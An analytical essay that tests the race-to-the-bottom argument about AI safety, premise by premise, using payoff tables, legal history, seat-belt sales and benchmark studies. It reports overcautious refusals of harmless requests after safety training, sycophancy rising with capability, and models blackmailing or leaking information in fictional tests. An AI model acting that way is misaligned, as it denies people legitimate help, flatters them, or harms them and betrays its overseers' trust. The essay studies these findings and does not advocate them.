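# Does competition erode safety and values? The race-to-the-bottom argument, premise by premise

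## What a race to the bottom is

A race to the bottom is a process in which competitors lower a standard step by step because each gains by going below the others, though all of them would prefer the higher standard. Lawyers and economists have long used the idea to explain lax company law, low business taxes and weak protection for workers. More recently, writers have applied it to the companies and states that develop artificial intelligence (AI). They argue that even developers that care about safety will give some of it up, because otherwise they would fall behind. Some extend it to anything people value, and to the long-term future as a whole.

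### Two developers and a testing schedule

Suppose two companies, A and B, are each about to release a similar AI model. Each must choose between its full programme of safety tests and a shortened one that gets the model out months sooner. The market is worth 14 points. If both companies release at the same time, each gets 7. If only one shortens its tests, it gets 11 and the other gets 3. But each shortened programme makes a serious accident more likely, and an accident at either company would frighten customers away from both, so each shortened programme loses each company 3 points on average. Subtracting these losses gives the payoffs below, with A's first in each cell.

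| | B tests fully | B shortens its tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 7, 7 | 0, 8 |
| **A shortens its tests** | 8, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests fully, A gets 7 by doing the same and 8 by shortening its tests. If B shortens its tests, A gets 0 by testing fully and 1 by shortening. Shortening earns A one more point either way, and B faces the same choice. So both shorten their tests and get 1 each, when they could have had 7 each by testing fully. They still split the market evenly, and the only lasting change is that both models are more dangerous.

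An *equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no competitor can gain by changing its own choice alone. The table has only one, in the bottom right corner. If one company alone went back to full testing, its payoff would fall from 1 to 0. Full testing by both is not an equilibrium, since either company could raise its payoff from 7 to 8 by testing less.

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by "defecting" (here, shortening) whatever the other does, yet both do worse when both defect than when both "cooperate" (here, test fully). If A thinks B will test fully with probability *p*, full testing is worth 7*p* to A and shortening is worth 8*p* + (1 − *p*), or 7*p* + 1. Shortening is worth one point more at every value of *p*, so more trust in B would not change A's decision, though it can in games with other payoffs.

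*Collective action problem* is the broader term. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) defines it as a situation in which all would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes defecting is in its own interest. Defecting only has to be the better choice given what each expects the others to do. A company that would gladly test fully if its rival did too, but expects the rival to cut corners, is in a collective action problem but not a prisoner's dilemma.

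An *externality* is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than whoever chose it. When A shortens its tests, B bears 3 points of the accident risk. B also loses 4 points of sales, but A gains those, while nobody gains what B loses from the accident risk. People outside both companies may suffer far more from an accident than either company does, and the table doesn't include their losses.

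The outcome depends on the sales that a company wins by shortening its testing, *g* (here 4), and the accident cost that each shortened programme puts on each company, *c* (here 3). Shortening changes a company's own payoff by *g* − *c*. If both shorten, the gains in sales cancel out and each company is worse off by 2*c*. The dilemma exists whenever *c* is above zero but below *g*. If courts, customers or regulators raised a company's own cost from shortening above 4 points, each company would do best to test fully. Askell and colleagues explain in much the same way why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on product safety. Regulation, liability and market forces make them bear more of the cost of failure, which raises the "bottom" to a level that most people accept.

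A single choice between two schedules leaves out the gradual part of the process. One company might cut a week from its tests to move ahead, and its rival might then cut a week to draw level. The gap between them is then the same as before, and so is the temptation to cut. Askell and colleagues say the cuts could continue until winning is barely worth anything to the winner. They add that being early must bring a real advantage. Where latecomers do as well by learning from the leader's mistakes, *g* is small and companies have little reason to race.

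### Where the phrase comes from

The idea entered American law through a case about chain stores. In *Louis K Liggett Co v Lee* (1933), the US Supreme Court considered a Florida law that charged them higher licence fees than independent shops. Justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting in part, recounted how the states had stopped restraining large companies. New York had capped the capital of a business corporation at $2 million until 1881, and then at $5 million. Smaller states, wanting the fees, then began to sell company charters on easier terms, and New Jersey allowed firms to incorporate there and do all their business elsewhere. New York dropped its cap in 1890, after companies had begun to leave. In 1892 its governor approved a special charter for General Electric on the ground that the firm would otherwise get one from New Jersey. "The race was one not of diligence but of laxity", Brandeis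 wrote. The phrase "race to the bottom" came later, though people often credit him with it. He did supply the argument's essential claim about motive, which is that the leading industrial states gave up their limits because they had come to think them futile, not because they had come to think them undesirable.

The law professor William Cary used almost the modern phrase in a 1974 article on Delaware, by then the favourite state for incorporation. *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability* (Swire, 1996) recounts that Cary condemned a "race for the bottom" in which states won charters by favouring managers over shareholders, and that he called for a federal minimum standard. Others applied the argument to environmental law, where they feared that states would relax pollution rules to attract factories, and to workplace safety and welfare. It also fitted older disputes, such as the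 one over child labour. Early in the twentieth century, industrial Northern states hesitated to restrict child labour because factories might move to the South, where it was still legal. Congress eventually set a national minimum standard, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1941. As international trade and investment grew, people also applied the phrase to countries that undercut one another's taxes and labour standards.

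### Three processes under one name

The phrase now covers three processes that work differently. In the simplest, competitors lower their own standards in the hope of winning, as the two developers do. Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance*, a handbook chapter written in 2022, cites Boeing's handling of its 737 MAX airliner and Uber's attempt to catch up in self-driving cars as cases where commercial pressure appears to have produced excessive risk. Dafoe applies the same reasoning to great powers, which might deploy unreliable military AI for fear that a rival will do so first.

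Brandeis and Cary described a less direct race, in which governments lower the rules that bind other people in order to attract or keep firms. Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, argue that this requires firms to move across borders in response to differences in regulation, and governments to set their rules with the aim of affecting those moves. They find that the two conditions rarely hold together. The government with the laxest rules does not always benefit, either. Brandeis noted that Arizona and South Dakota, which offered charters at bargain prices, attracted such dubious companies that investors grew wary and respectable incorporators stayed away. The two kinds of race can also reinforce each other. Askell and colleagues point out that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so a country that tried to stop its developers from cutting corners might have to compete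 with laxer countries to keep them.

The third process is the displacement of whole ways of life. The competitors may be organisations, countries or, eventually, autonomous AI systems, and they may erode privacy, equality or any other value that takes effort or resources to maintain. Dafoe uses the term *value erosion* for the general pattern, in which competition puts pressure on anything of value that trades off against performance in a high-stakes contest. He worries that, in the long run, ungoverned military and economic competition could draw humanity towards whatever survives best in the contest, whether or not it is good for anyone.

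Evidence about one of these processes does not easily carry over to another. Even if American states had never relaxed a pollution rule to win a factory, an AI company might still shorten its tests when a rival is a month ahead, because a test schedule is easy to change and a factory is expensive to move.

### Changing one's mind and losing one's place

Two mechanisms can lower a standard, and writers on value erosion often fail to distinguish them. In the *incentive version*, the same competitors stay in place and choose to sacrifice a value. New York, for example, removed its own cap on corporate capital, though by Brandeis's account it still believed in the restriction.

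In the *selection version*, competitors who lack a value displace those who keep it, whatever anyone chooses. Imagine an industry in which half the sales belong to companies that always test for 24 weeks and half to companies that always test for four. The quicker companies grow by 50 per cent a year and the careful ones by 20 per cent. After ten years the careful companies have grown but hold less than a tenth of the market. The average testing time, weighted by sales, has fallen from 14 weeks to about six, although no company has changed its policy.

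Good intentions can be enough to resist the pressure in the incentive version, but they can put a company at a disadvantage in the selection version. In the payoff table, a company gains only one point by shortening its testing. If A's managers cared enough about harm to the public to count it as a loss of two points to themselves, they would test fully whatever B did. But if B shortened its testing, A would earn 0 and B would earn 8. If this year's earnings pay for next year's models, A may not be able to compete for long.

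The selection version, however, assumes that the careless grow faster for long enough to matter, that the careful cannot recover, and that no newcomers with high standards arrive to replace them. In the industry above, one bad accident at a four-week company could reverse the growth rates. The incentive version needs none of these assumptions, since it can operate in a single decision, but it depends on how the decision-makers see their own interests, which a change of law or leadership can alter.

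### Why a lower standard is not enough

A fall in standards under competition is a race to the bottom only if the result is bad. Swire separated the two claims that the phrase merges, a descriptive claim that competition leads to laxer rules (a "race to laxity") and a judgement that the result is bad (a "race to undesirability"). Cary and his chief critic, Ralph Winter, agreed on the first and disagreed on the second. Winter held that competition between states improved company law. Managers who incorporated in a state that let them exploit shareholders would find capital harder to raise, and would see their share price fall and a takeover become more likely. If he was right, shareholders were better off without the old restrictions. Competition can also produce bad results by making rules stricter. Swire's example is local opposition to new facilities, which can make rules so strict that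 they block projects that would do more good than harm overall.

In a price war, every shop would prefer that all of them kept prices high, but each cuts its own. This collective action problem is mostly good for customers, and antitrust law exists partly to stop sellers from solving such problems by agreement. So a collective action problem among competitors may not be one that others should want solved. The case for solving it is stronger when developers cut safety testing, because an accident can hurt the public as well as the companies. Even so, some tests may cost more than they are worth, and a developer does no harm by dropping those.

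A standard can also fall or stay low for reasons unrelated to competition. Carruthers and Lamoreaux find that when rules in different places do converge, the cause is more often deliberate harmonisation or imitation than competition for firms. Swire argues that states may protect the environment too little because they measure the benefits badly, because pollution drifts across their borders, or because industry has more influence over officials than the public does.

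A competitor's behaviour should be compared with what it would have done without rivals. In the payoff table, a company alone in the market would keep all 14 points however long it tested, and would lose 3 by shortening its tests. It would therefore test fully, so competition accounts for the whole decline. If the full programme cost 7 points more to run than the short one, however, the lone company would shorten its tests, and two rivals would each prefer that both of them shorten. An observer would see the same hurried releases, but competition would not be the cause. The public might still be in danger, but a truce between the companies would not protect it.

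## How the argument has been stated, and its seven premises

The modern argument took shape in five texts published between 2014 and 2022. One is a blog essay about civilisation in general, and another is a paper about AI companies. Dafoe wrote the other three, which connect the two subjects.

### A general theory of traps

The blogger Scott Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, put the argument in its broadest form. He took the name Moloch from an Allen Ginsberg poem and used it for systems that their members hate but cannot change by acting alone. In ten of his 14 examples, competition is fierce enough to drive standards down. These include arms races, sweatshops whose owners would go bankrupt if they paid more, and couples who both take jobs to outbid other couples for houses near good schools. In the other four, which include science and corporate subsidies, competition is weaker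 and only stops people from making improvements that most of them would welcome.

The ten share a pattern. Competitors want more of X, and they find a way to get it by giving up something else they value. Those who make this trade prosper, and those who refuse die out. Once all the survivors have made it, their relative positions are about the same as before, but they have lost the other thing they valued. The process then repeats with whatever is left to give up.

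Alexander illustrates this with rats on an island that has more food than they need. They eat well and make art until their population reaches ten thousand, the most the island can feed. One sect then gives up art to spend more time looking for food. It loses slightly fewer members in each generation than the others, and eventually no rat makes art. This is the selection version of the argument. The housing example is the incentive version, because the couples choose to take second jobs and nobody replaces them. Alexander moves between the two without comment, as when he writes that once one competitor gives up a value, the rest must follow "or be outcompeted and replaced".

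He also explains why most people do not already live at subsistence level, and names four restraints:

- Spare resources let people afford things that do not help them compete.
- Physical limits stop some sacrifices from paying, since exhausted workers produce less.
- Many contests reward serving people. A coffee plantation that sold bad coffee would lose its customers, and one that paid too little would lose its workers.
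- People coordinate through governments, professions and social codes.

Alexander expects technology to overcome these restraints. The plantation could sell more coffee by using a pesticide that raises yields but secretly makes customers ill. If a robot picks coffee more cheaply than people do, the owner has no commercial reason to keep workers content. A country could not escape the competition by walling itself off, because it would still face rivals outside. Alexander hopes for a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is powerful enough to end the competition.

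His examples show that such traps exist, but not how common they are, because he chose cases in which competitors gave in to the pressure. Estimating how often they give in would also require counting the cases in which competitors could have gained by dropping a value but kept it.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that Alexander appears to assume wholly selfish competitors, and that making them only 95 per cent selfish would do much to improve the result. The payoff table for the two AI developers allows a rough test of this. Whatever B does, A gains one point by shortening its tests, and B loses seven. A would therefore test fully if it gave B's losses more than a seventh, or about 14 per cent, of the weight it gives its own. A weight of 5 per cent would be enough only if the public also lost more than 13 points and A gave those losses the same weight. So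 a little concern for others can be enough when they have a great deal to lose. It would not have saved the rats who made art, however, because they lost their place by caring about something other than food.

### The argument comes to AI

In an August 2018 research agenda, Dafoe listed four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI: durable totalitarian rule, war between great powers, superhuman systems whose goals conflict with human values, and "systematic value erosion from competition". The last could happen even if humanity escaped the other three. Each actor would repeatedly face a steep trade-off between its final values, meaning the things it wants for their own sake, and adapting to the competition to gain power and wealth.

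The word "repeatedly" is essential because a company that neglects something it values in order to gain power may be able to use that power to restore it later. A developer might stop funding medical research for two years, win the market, and then fund ten times as much. The value disappears for good only if the next contest always starts before the winner can restore what it neglected. Dafoe did not argue in the agenda that this would happen.

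A later passage defines technology races by the large gains that come from relative advantage. These gains give racers strong incentives to trade away other values, and Dafoe names safety, transparency, accountability and democracy. What follows is mostly questions for researchers, including how norms, treaties or institutions might prevent or end a race. He regarded the four risks as externalities and thought that the right institutions could greatly reduce them and perhaps eliminate them. The agenda therefore describes what could go wrong without such institutions, but doesn't predict that people will fail to build them.

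Askell and colleagues (2019) made a narrower argument and were more open about its assumptions. They describe their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios. It assumes that moving first brings at least a moderate advantage, that no company has an entrenched lead, and that a company could use the resources it spends on responsible development to go faster instead. Responsible development may still speed a company up, as long as other uses of those resources would speed it up more. The race need not end, since companies may compete indefinitely to stay ahead. The analysis also treats companies as if they cared only about profit. Askell and colleagues do not believe this, and they warn that treating companies this way can make it true.

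They then explain why the forces that make other products safe may be weaker for AI. Customers cannot easily judge a complex model, and developers and regulators may also struggle to measure its risks. Many harms fall on people who never bought the product. A company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so it has less reason to guard against the worst disasters.

Askell and colleagues name five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

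- *High trust*: each company expects the others to cooperate.
- *Shared upside*: all of them gain a lot if all cooperate.
- *Low exposure*: a company that cooperates alone loses little.
- *Low advantage*: a company that defects alone gains little.
- *Shared downside*: all of them do badly if all defect.

The conditions affect one another. In the two developers' table, A would shorten its tests however much it trusted B to test fully. Suppose bad publicity cut the payoff for being the only company to shorten its tests from 8 to 6. If A thinks B will test fully with probability *p*, full testing is worth 7*p* to A, and shortening is worth 6*p* + (1 − *p*), or 5*p* + 1. A then does better by testing fully whenever *p* is above one half. If loyal customers also raised the payoff for being the only company to test fully from 0 to half a point, *p* would only have to exceed one third.

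In this account, all the companies could survive and still sell more dangerous products than any of them wanted to. Askell and colleagues also leave open whether AI development will become a collective action problem, and how bad the problem would be.

### From safety to anything of value

Dafoe returned to value erosion in a September 2020 essay. He began with the familiar case of developers cutting corners because competition is intense and safety trades off against performance. He wrote that a trade-off between performance and "any human value" can have the same effect. He cited earlier discussions of the idea, including a 2004 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He also classed value erosion as what he calls a structural risk, one for which it is hard to blame any one person. For example, the combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl and climate change without anyone intending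 either.

Dafoe sets out the step more fully in the "Value erosion" section of the 2022 handbook chapter. He writes that most of his worries about an AI race come from a trade-off between safety and performance, combined with incentives to give up safety for performance. He then generalises this claim about accidents to value erosion by replacing safety with "something of value". He adds that, in the long run, competition could spread kinds of organisation, country or autonomous AI that lock in undesirable values.

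The argument can validly be extended from safety to other values, but only where there is a trade-off between the value and competitiveness. If dropping a safeguard and dropping a privacy rule would each save a company a month, it has the same competitive reason to do either. We need separate evidence of a trade-off for each value, because safety tests clearly take time, while honesty may help a company keep its customers.

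Safety also differs from many other values in who bears the loss. An accident can ruin the company that caused it, so rivals have a selfish reason to want everyone to be careful. A company that sells its users' data leaves them worse off but may lose nothing it cares about. It may therefore not want a stricter common standard, in which case the companies have no collective action problem to solve.

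Decision-makers who sacrifice a value are responding to incentives, but the last part of the passage describes a different mechanism, in which some systems spread by outgrowing others. To connect the two, Dafoe would need to show that those who give up a value also grow at the expense of those who keep it, and that those who keep it do not recover. He presents this as a possibility and says that the mechanisms need much more work.

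Dafoe is also tentative about the section's examples, saying that the values global economic competition is eroding "could include" competitive markets, privacy and relative equality.

For competitive markets, he cites notes that Mark Zuckerberg prepared for an appearance before Congress. If asked about breaking up Facebook, Zuckerberg planned to say that it would weaken an important American asset and strengthen Chinese companies. Rivalry between countries would then erode competition between companies, because the US government would tolerate a dominant firm for the sake of national strength. But Zuckerberg, whose company might be broken up, had reason to make this argument whether or not it was true. The trade-off is real only if one large firm would do better against foreign rivals than several smaller ones, and his notes are no evidence of that.

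Privacy is a more plausible case. A company that collects more data may sell better-targeted advertising, and its rivals may then have to follow. But a monopolist could use the data just as well, and its users would have nowhere else to go. Many people also give up data willingly in exchange for free services, and governments watch their own citizens for reasons unrelated to foreign rivals. Losses of privacy can also sometimes be reversed. Dafoe mentions elsewhere in the chapter that Congress legislated on domestic surveillance after Edward Snowden exposed secret US programmes.

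Competition could reduce equality through taxes. If AI companies can easily move their capital, countries may cut taxes to keep them and have less money to redistribute. Dafoe raised this possibility in 2018 but left it open, since the companies' assets and markets may be too tied to particular places. AI could also increase inequality directly, by reducing the share of income that goes to workers. In that case, nobody would have sacrificed equality in order to compete, and ending the competition might not restore it.

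The chapter's introduction adds sustainability to the list, and sustainability fits the argument better. A factory that pays for cleaner production has higher costs than a rival that does not, and most of the damage from pollution falls on other people.

### Who loses?

In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith complained that Alexander's essay does not adequately separate two kinds of contest. A *negative-sum* contest, as Carlsmith uses the term, leaves all participants worse off than some available alternative would. For example, two countries may each build a large arsenal because the other has one, though both would rather have small arsenals and spend the money elsewhere. In the other kind, people with good values lose to rivals whose values give them an advantage, and the rivals may be content with the result.

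The two cases need different remedies. Both countries in the arms race have a reason to sign a treaty, if each can trust the other to keep it. But a company that is winning because it doesn't care about privacy would lose its lead by agreeing to protect privacy, and would get nothing it wants in return. Somebody would have to force it to agree or compensate it. Carlsmith considers this the harder problem, and much of his talk is about whether good values can survive such contests in the very long term.

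Alexander's examples differ in whether the competitors would want an agreement to limit the competition. The couples who take second jobs to outbid each other for houses might all welcome a ban on second jobs. The rats who gave up art may not miss it, in which case they would have no reason to agree to restore it. Alexander's summary, that everyone ends up worse off, describes the couples better than the rats.

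Carlsmith's distinction concerns who loses, so it does not match the one between incentives and selection, which concerns how a value is lost. Cancer, another of Alexander's examples, spreads by selection among cells, but the winning cells lose too because they kill the body they live in. Incentives may lead a company that values privacy to choose to abandon it to keep up with a rival that never cared about it, but only the first company loses something it valued.

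### The argument in seven premises

Taken together, the five texts make seven separate claims.

1. *Rivalry.* Two or more competitors want something they cannot all have, and how much each gets depends on how well it does compared with the others. This would be false if latecomers did as well as leaders, or if one competitor were so far ahead that nothing its rivals did could threaten it.

2. *Trade-off.* Keeping the value costs a competitor some speed, capability, market share or military strength. This would be false if the value paid for itself, as safety does when customers can recognise it and will pay for it.

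3. *Private gain.* Given what it expects its rivals to do, a competitor that gives up some of the value gains more, by its own standards, than it loses. This would be false if enough of the harm fell on the competitor itself, or if its leaders cared enough about the value to accept a worse position.

4. *No mutual restraint.* The competitors do not reach and keep an understanding among themselves to preserve the value. This would be false if trust, reputation or the prospect of retaliation led each to keep the value as long as the others did.

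5. *No enforced floor.* No law, treaty or verified agreement holds all the competitors to an adequate minimum. This would be false if such a minimum existed, covered every competitor that mattered, including those abroad, and had penalties large enough to deter them.

6. *Lasting displacement.* Competitors that give up the value take customers, resources or territory from those that keep it, and nobody who holds the value wins them back. This would be false if carelessness led to ruinous failures, if the winners took up the value again once they were secure, or if newcomers brought it back.

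7. *Serious net loss.* What people lose is large, and it outweighs whatever the same competition gives them, such as cheaper products or faster medical progress. This would be false if the loss were small, if people could easily repair it, or if the benefits were greater.

*Conclusion.* Competition will leave much less of the value than there would otherwise have been, and the world will be worse for it.

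Private gain here means the gain before any agreement or penalty takes effect, because otherwise a well-enforced fine would make two premises false at once. The two developers' table satisfies every premise except lasting displacement. The companies compete for the same customers, full testing takes time, and shortening the tests earns a company one extra point. They have no agreement and no regulator. Together they end up with 2 points instead of 14, and the public faces more danger. But both stay in business with equal market shares.

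The incentive version does not require lasting displacement, because the same competitors remain and change their behaviour. The damage may therefore be easier to undo. If the companies still care about safety, a new law or a truce could bring back the full tests. In that case, the argument requires a loss that is serious even if the race is brief, such as a single accident that kills many people.

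The selection version does not need the premise of private gain. A company may keep a value out of conviction, even at great sacrifice, and still lose its place to a company that does not. This version still needs the other six premises, but two of them take a different form. A voluntary agreement has to include competitors who never cared about the value, or they will grow and displace those who signed. Asking the survivors what they prefer cannot measure the loss, since they may be satisfied with a world that others would think impoverished.

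Any complete version of the argument needs either private gain or lasting displacement. A writer who switches between incentives and selection can seem to need neither. If a critic says that a careful company has good reasons to stay careful, the writer can answer that the company will disappear. If the critic says that careful companies often survive, the writer can answer that they will change their policy. Each answer relies on a different premise and needs its own evidence.

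The table shows which premises each text states in the passages that set out the argument. "Implicit" means the reasoning depends on a premise those passages do not state. "Partly" means the passages call the loss grave but do not weigh it against the benefits of competition.

| Premise | Alexander | Dafoe, 2018 | Askell and colleagues | Dafoe, 2020 | Dafoe, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | stated | stated | stated | stated | stated |
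| Trade-off | stated | stated | stated | stated | stated |
| Private gain | stated | stated | stated | stated | stated |
| No mutual restraint | stated | implicit | stated | implicit | stated |
| No enforced floor | stated | stated | stated | implicit | stated |
| Lasting displacement | stated | implicit | not needed | stated | stated |
| Serious net loss | stated | partly | stated | partly | stated |

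Alexander states all seven premises but defends them mostly with illustrations. Dafoe also covers all seven in his chapter and answers the objection that competition and technology have so far tended to improve human life, but he claims only that values could erode. Askell and colleagues give the most detail on when their premises would fail, partly because they make no claim about who survives in the long run.

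Each of the seven premises can also be true to a greater or lesser degree. If keeping a value slows a company by one day a year, the trade-off is real but will seldom decide who wins. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft paper on competition between states, notes that researchers had long known that externalities and competition increase risk-taking, but had not adequately studied what makes the effect stronger or weaker, such as how sharply safety trades off against performance and how far apart the competitors are.

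## Does safety cost competitive performance?

A commenter on Dafoe's 2020 essay objected to the trade-off premise, arguing that customers often want safety and will pay extra for it, as they do with cars and baby products, so companies advertise it and compete to provide it. On this view, a company leaves out a safeguard mainly when its customers think the improvement is too small to justify the price. The commenter still expected competition to make AI less safe, but because of the harm that falls on people other than the company and its customers.

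Another reader answered that carmakers had taken decades to make seat belts standard. The first reader replied that the public hadn't wanted them, and cited a claim that only 2 per cent of Ford buyers in the 1950s chose the $27 seat-belt option.

### The seat belts of 1956

The 2 per cent figure also appears in popular histories such as America Comes Alive's *The Crusaders Who Campaigned for Car Safety*, which applies it to belts and padded dashboards together. The figure is almost certainly too low. Ronan's *Seat Belts* (1979), a history written for the US Department of Transportation, reports that buyers ordered belts on 11.2 per cent of Ford's 1956 cars and padding on 45 per cent. Ford charged $25 for both or $16 for padding alone, so the belts added $9. Ronan puts the share of buyers who took belts across the whole industry at no more than 5 to 7 per cent.

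Ford had reason to exaggerate demand, but its supply problems also suggest that more than 2 per cent of its customers ordered seat belts. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford Division, told a congressional subcommittee in 1956 that Ford had suddenly needed 1,000 buckles a day from manufacturers used to supplying about 50 a month. If 2 per cent of the division's 1.47 million customers had ordered two belts each, Ford would have needed fewer than 60,000 buckles all year, or about two months' supply at McNamara's rate. He said dealers were still running short.

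By the corrected figure, belts sold better in their first year than power steering did in its own, when only 4 per cent of buyers ordered it, but almost nine buyers in ten still went without them. Offering belts as an option carried little risk for Ford. Making them standard would have been expensive, because belts cost Ford about $5 each and putting five in every car would have cost more than $37 million, mostly for people who had not asked for them.

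Ford promoted its safety features heavily in the autumn of 1955 and dropped the theme early the next year. The Henry Ford museum's note *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"* records that the campaign did not increase sales and that many in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell". But the whole market shrank in 1956, and Ford's share rose slightly, from 27.6 to 28.4 per cent. This rise is weak evidence that safety sold cars, but it doesn't suggest that safety drove buyers away.

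The campaign also influenced Ford's largest rival, General Motors, which had said it would not offer seat belts but made them optional in late 1955, after Ford began to advertise them. For a few months, then, competition raised safety. Ronan repeats an allegation by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader that General Motors executives pressed Ford to stop because talk of crashes would spoil the pleasure of driving and hurt everyone's sales. If Nader was right, the companies' shared interest in not discussing crashes ended competition that had been making cars safer.

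According to Fortune (2026), airlines kept mountains, night flying and maintenance work out of their advertisements because each might make people think of a crash. Customers can therefore care a great deal about safety without rewarding the company that advertises it.

Customers' preferences also change. Only 14 per cent of Americans regularly wore seat belts in the early 1980s, although the law had required them in new cars since 1968 (Roos 2020, *When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire*). Ignorance only partly explains this, since in a 1985 study cited by Marist Poll, 86 per cent of Americans believed that belts saved lives but 41 per cent used them. Yet a market study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (1980) had found that car buyers, who thought mostly about price and fuel, began to care about safety once they learned which features were available. By 2013, 58 per cent of the Ford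 Fusions sold had a backup camera and 72 per cent had a system that warns of traffic crossing behind the car (Geiger 2013).

### The safety that customers do not buy

Dafoe replied to the objection by saying that he meant the safety of the developer, and perhaps of the world, rather than the safety of customers, who can choose what to buy. A seat belt protects the people in the car, including the buyer, but not pedestrians. Dafoe agreed that competition encourages safety wherever safety helps a company win, and suggested that "safety" should refer to what remains after setting that part aside, or *residual safety*.

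If we count as safety work only what doesn't help a company compete, part of the premise is true by definition, and no evidence could show that such work helps. But it doesn't necessarily reduce sales. Suppose a developer employs 100 engineers, five of whom guard against disasters that its customers would never notice. Whether assigning them to this work reduces sales depends on what they could do elsewhere in the company. If the company has plenty of engineers but too little computing power, moving the five to product work might add almost nothing to sales.

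The definition also doesn't specify how much residual safety there is or how much harm it prevents. If customers already paid for nearly all the safety that matters, the premise would be true, but competition would put little important safety at risk. Dafoe's reply therefore defends the premise against the examples of cars and baby products, but doesn't show that the premise is important.

To avoid circular reasoning, researchers would have to choose safety measures by the harm they prevent, before looking at their effect on performance. They could then build the same system with and without each measure and compare speed, cost and ability. If a measure improved performance, the premise would be false for that measure.

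A rougher test compares different models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability tests into a single measure of capability, which captured about 71 per cent of the variation in those scores. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that one factor explained 79 per cent of the variation among more recent leading models, so using a single measure is still reasonable. Ren and colleagues then checked how closely scores on each of several safety tests followed their capability measure, on a scale from −1 to 1.

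More capable models were better at recognising everyday moral considerations (correlation 0.82) and avoiding common misconceptions (0.81), so a developer that pursues capability will probably improve both without trying. How well a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy had little to do with how accurate it was (0.20). Resistance to *sycophancy*, the habit of repeating back the answer a user prefers, got worse as capability rose (−0.67), so competing on capability doesn't help with sycophancy and may make it worse. But these correlations don't measure how much capability a developer would lose by making a model safer. A developer might be able to make a model much less sycophantic with almost no loss of capability, and comparing it with other companies' models would not reveal that.

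*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran newer safety tests on up to 22 models. After adjusting for the models' general knowledge, it found no detectable link between three safety scores and success at a set of retail tasks. With so few models, the study could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.62 or stronger, so it could have missed a moderate trade-off. Models with more knowledge did better at the retail tasks but were more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios.

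Models of similar ability also differed widely in safety. Llama-3.1-70B, Nova-Pro and Mistral-Large all scored between 44 and 47 per cent on a difficult science test. On a test of whether an AI agent carries out harmful tasks, where 1 is safest, they scored 0.78, 0.75 and 0.24. This suggests that a developer can make a model much safer than a rival's without making it noticeably less able. But the safety score counts an agent as safe if it tries to do harm and fails, so a model can score well because it is less able. The highest score went to Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models on the science test.

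### Which AI safety work pays for itself

AI developers do several kinds of work in the name of safety, and each affects their competitiveness differently.

| Work | How it helps a developer compete | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and following instructions | Customers get what they asked for | Training effort, which sales can repay |
| Testing before release | Finds faults that would drive customers away | Staff, computing power and time |
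| Refusing harmful requests | Avoids scandals and lawsuits | Turns away some people with harmless requests |
| Security | Stops rivals from stealing models | Money, and slower work for researchers |
| Delaying a release | Allows time to fix faults | Sales, and perhaps the lead |

Reliability is the clearest case of safety work that helps a company compete. Ren and colleagues found that a model's scores on tests of how much people like its answers mostly follow its capability. Developers often present these tests as tests of alignment. Kahn (2025) reported in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* that the company's emphasis on safety was helping it win large business customers. This is the objection about cars and baby products applied to AI. But a bank that chooses a dependable model is protecting itself, and its choice isn't evidence that it would pay more for a model less likely to help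 a stranger build a weapon.

Only some of the work in both testing and security is profitable. The first weeks of testing may catch faults that customers would notice, while later weeks go into looking for rare disasters. A company gains by keeping its models from a rival, but it may gain much less from the far more expensive defences needed against a foreign intelligence service, even if those defences would make the public much safer.

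Safety work most clearly hurts competitiveness when it delays a release. Suppose a company can sell a model for 26 weeks before something better replaces it. If the replacement arrives on the same date regardless, four more weeks of testing take away about 15 per cent of the selling time. If progress speeds up and models last only 13 weeks, the same tests take away about 31 per cent, twice the share.

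### Measuring the alignment tax

An *alignment tax* or *safety tax* is the ability a model loses when its developer makes it safer. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces research on it to a 2021 paper led by Amanda Askell. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. It is the drop in the model's average score on reasoning tasks after safety training, or zero if the score rises.

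Safety training can greatly reduce a model's performance. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports the results of training one reasoning model on each of two sets of safety examples. Average accuracy fell by 7 points with SafeChain, whose examples came from another reasoning model, and by 31 points with DirectRefusal, which made the model safer than SafeChain did. A company that had to choose between these two methods would face the trade-off between safety and performance that the race argument assumes.

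Later methods have reduced the loss. At each training step, Sun and colleagues' method calculates one small adjustment to the model that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes only the part of the safety adjustment that works directly against reasoning. For example, if the safety adjustment consists of three units in a direction that doesn't affect reasoning and one unit that makes reasoning worse, the method drops only that one unit. This prevents the direct loss at each step, but smaller indirect losses can still build up.

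The researchers tested the approach on a model with seven billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its average safety score rose from 44 to 93, while its average score on mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8, so the tax, as they defined it, was 0.7 points. The training used only about 2,000 examples and eight processors.

But the definition leaves out wrongful refusals. On tests designed to provoke them, the original model refused 5 per cent of harmless requests, and after safety training it refused 48 per cent. When Sun and colleagues added examples of harmless requests to the training, the figure fell to 22 per cent, still more than four times the original rate. Much of the performance loss had moved from reasoning to refusals. Most customers would notice a smaller change, because everyday requests seldom look as suspicious as those in the tests. But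 a security researcher or a nurse, whose harmless requests look suspicious more often, might switch to a rival.

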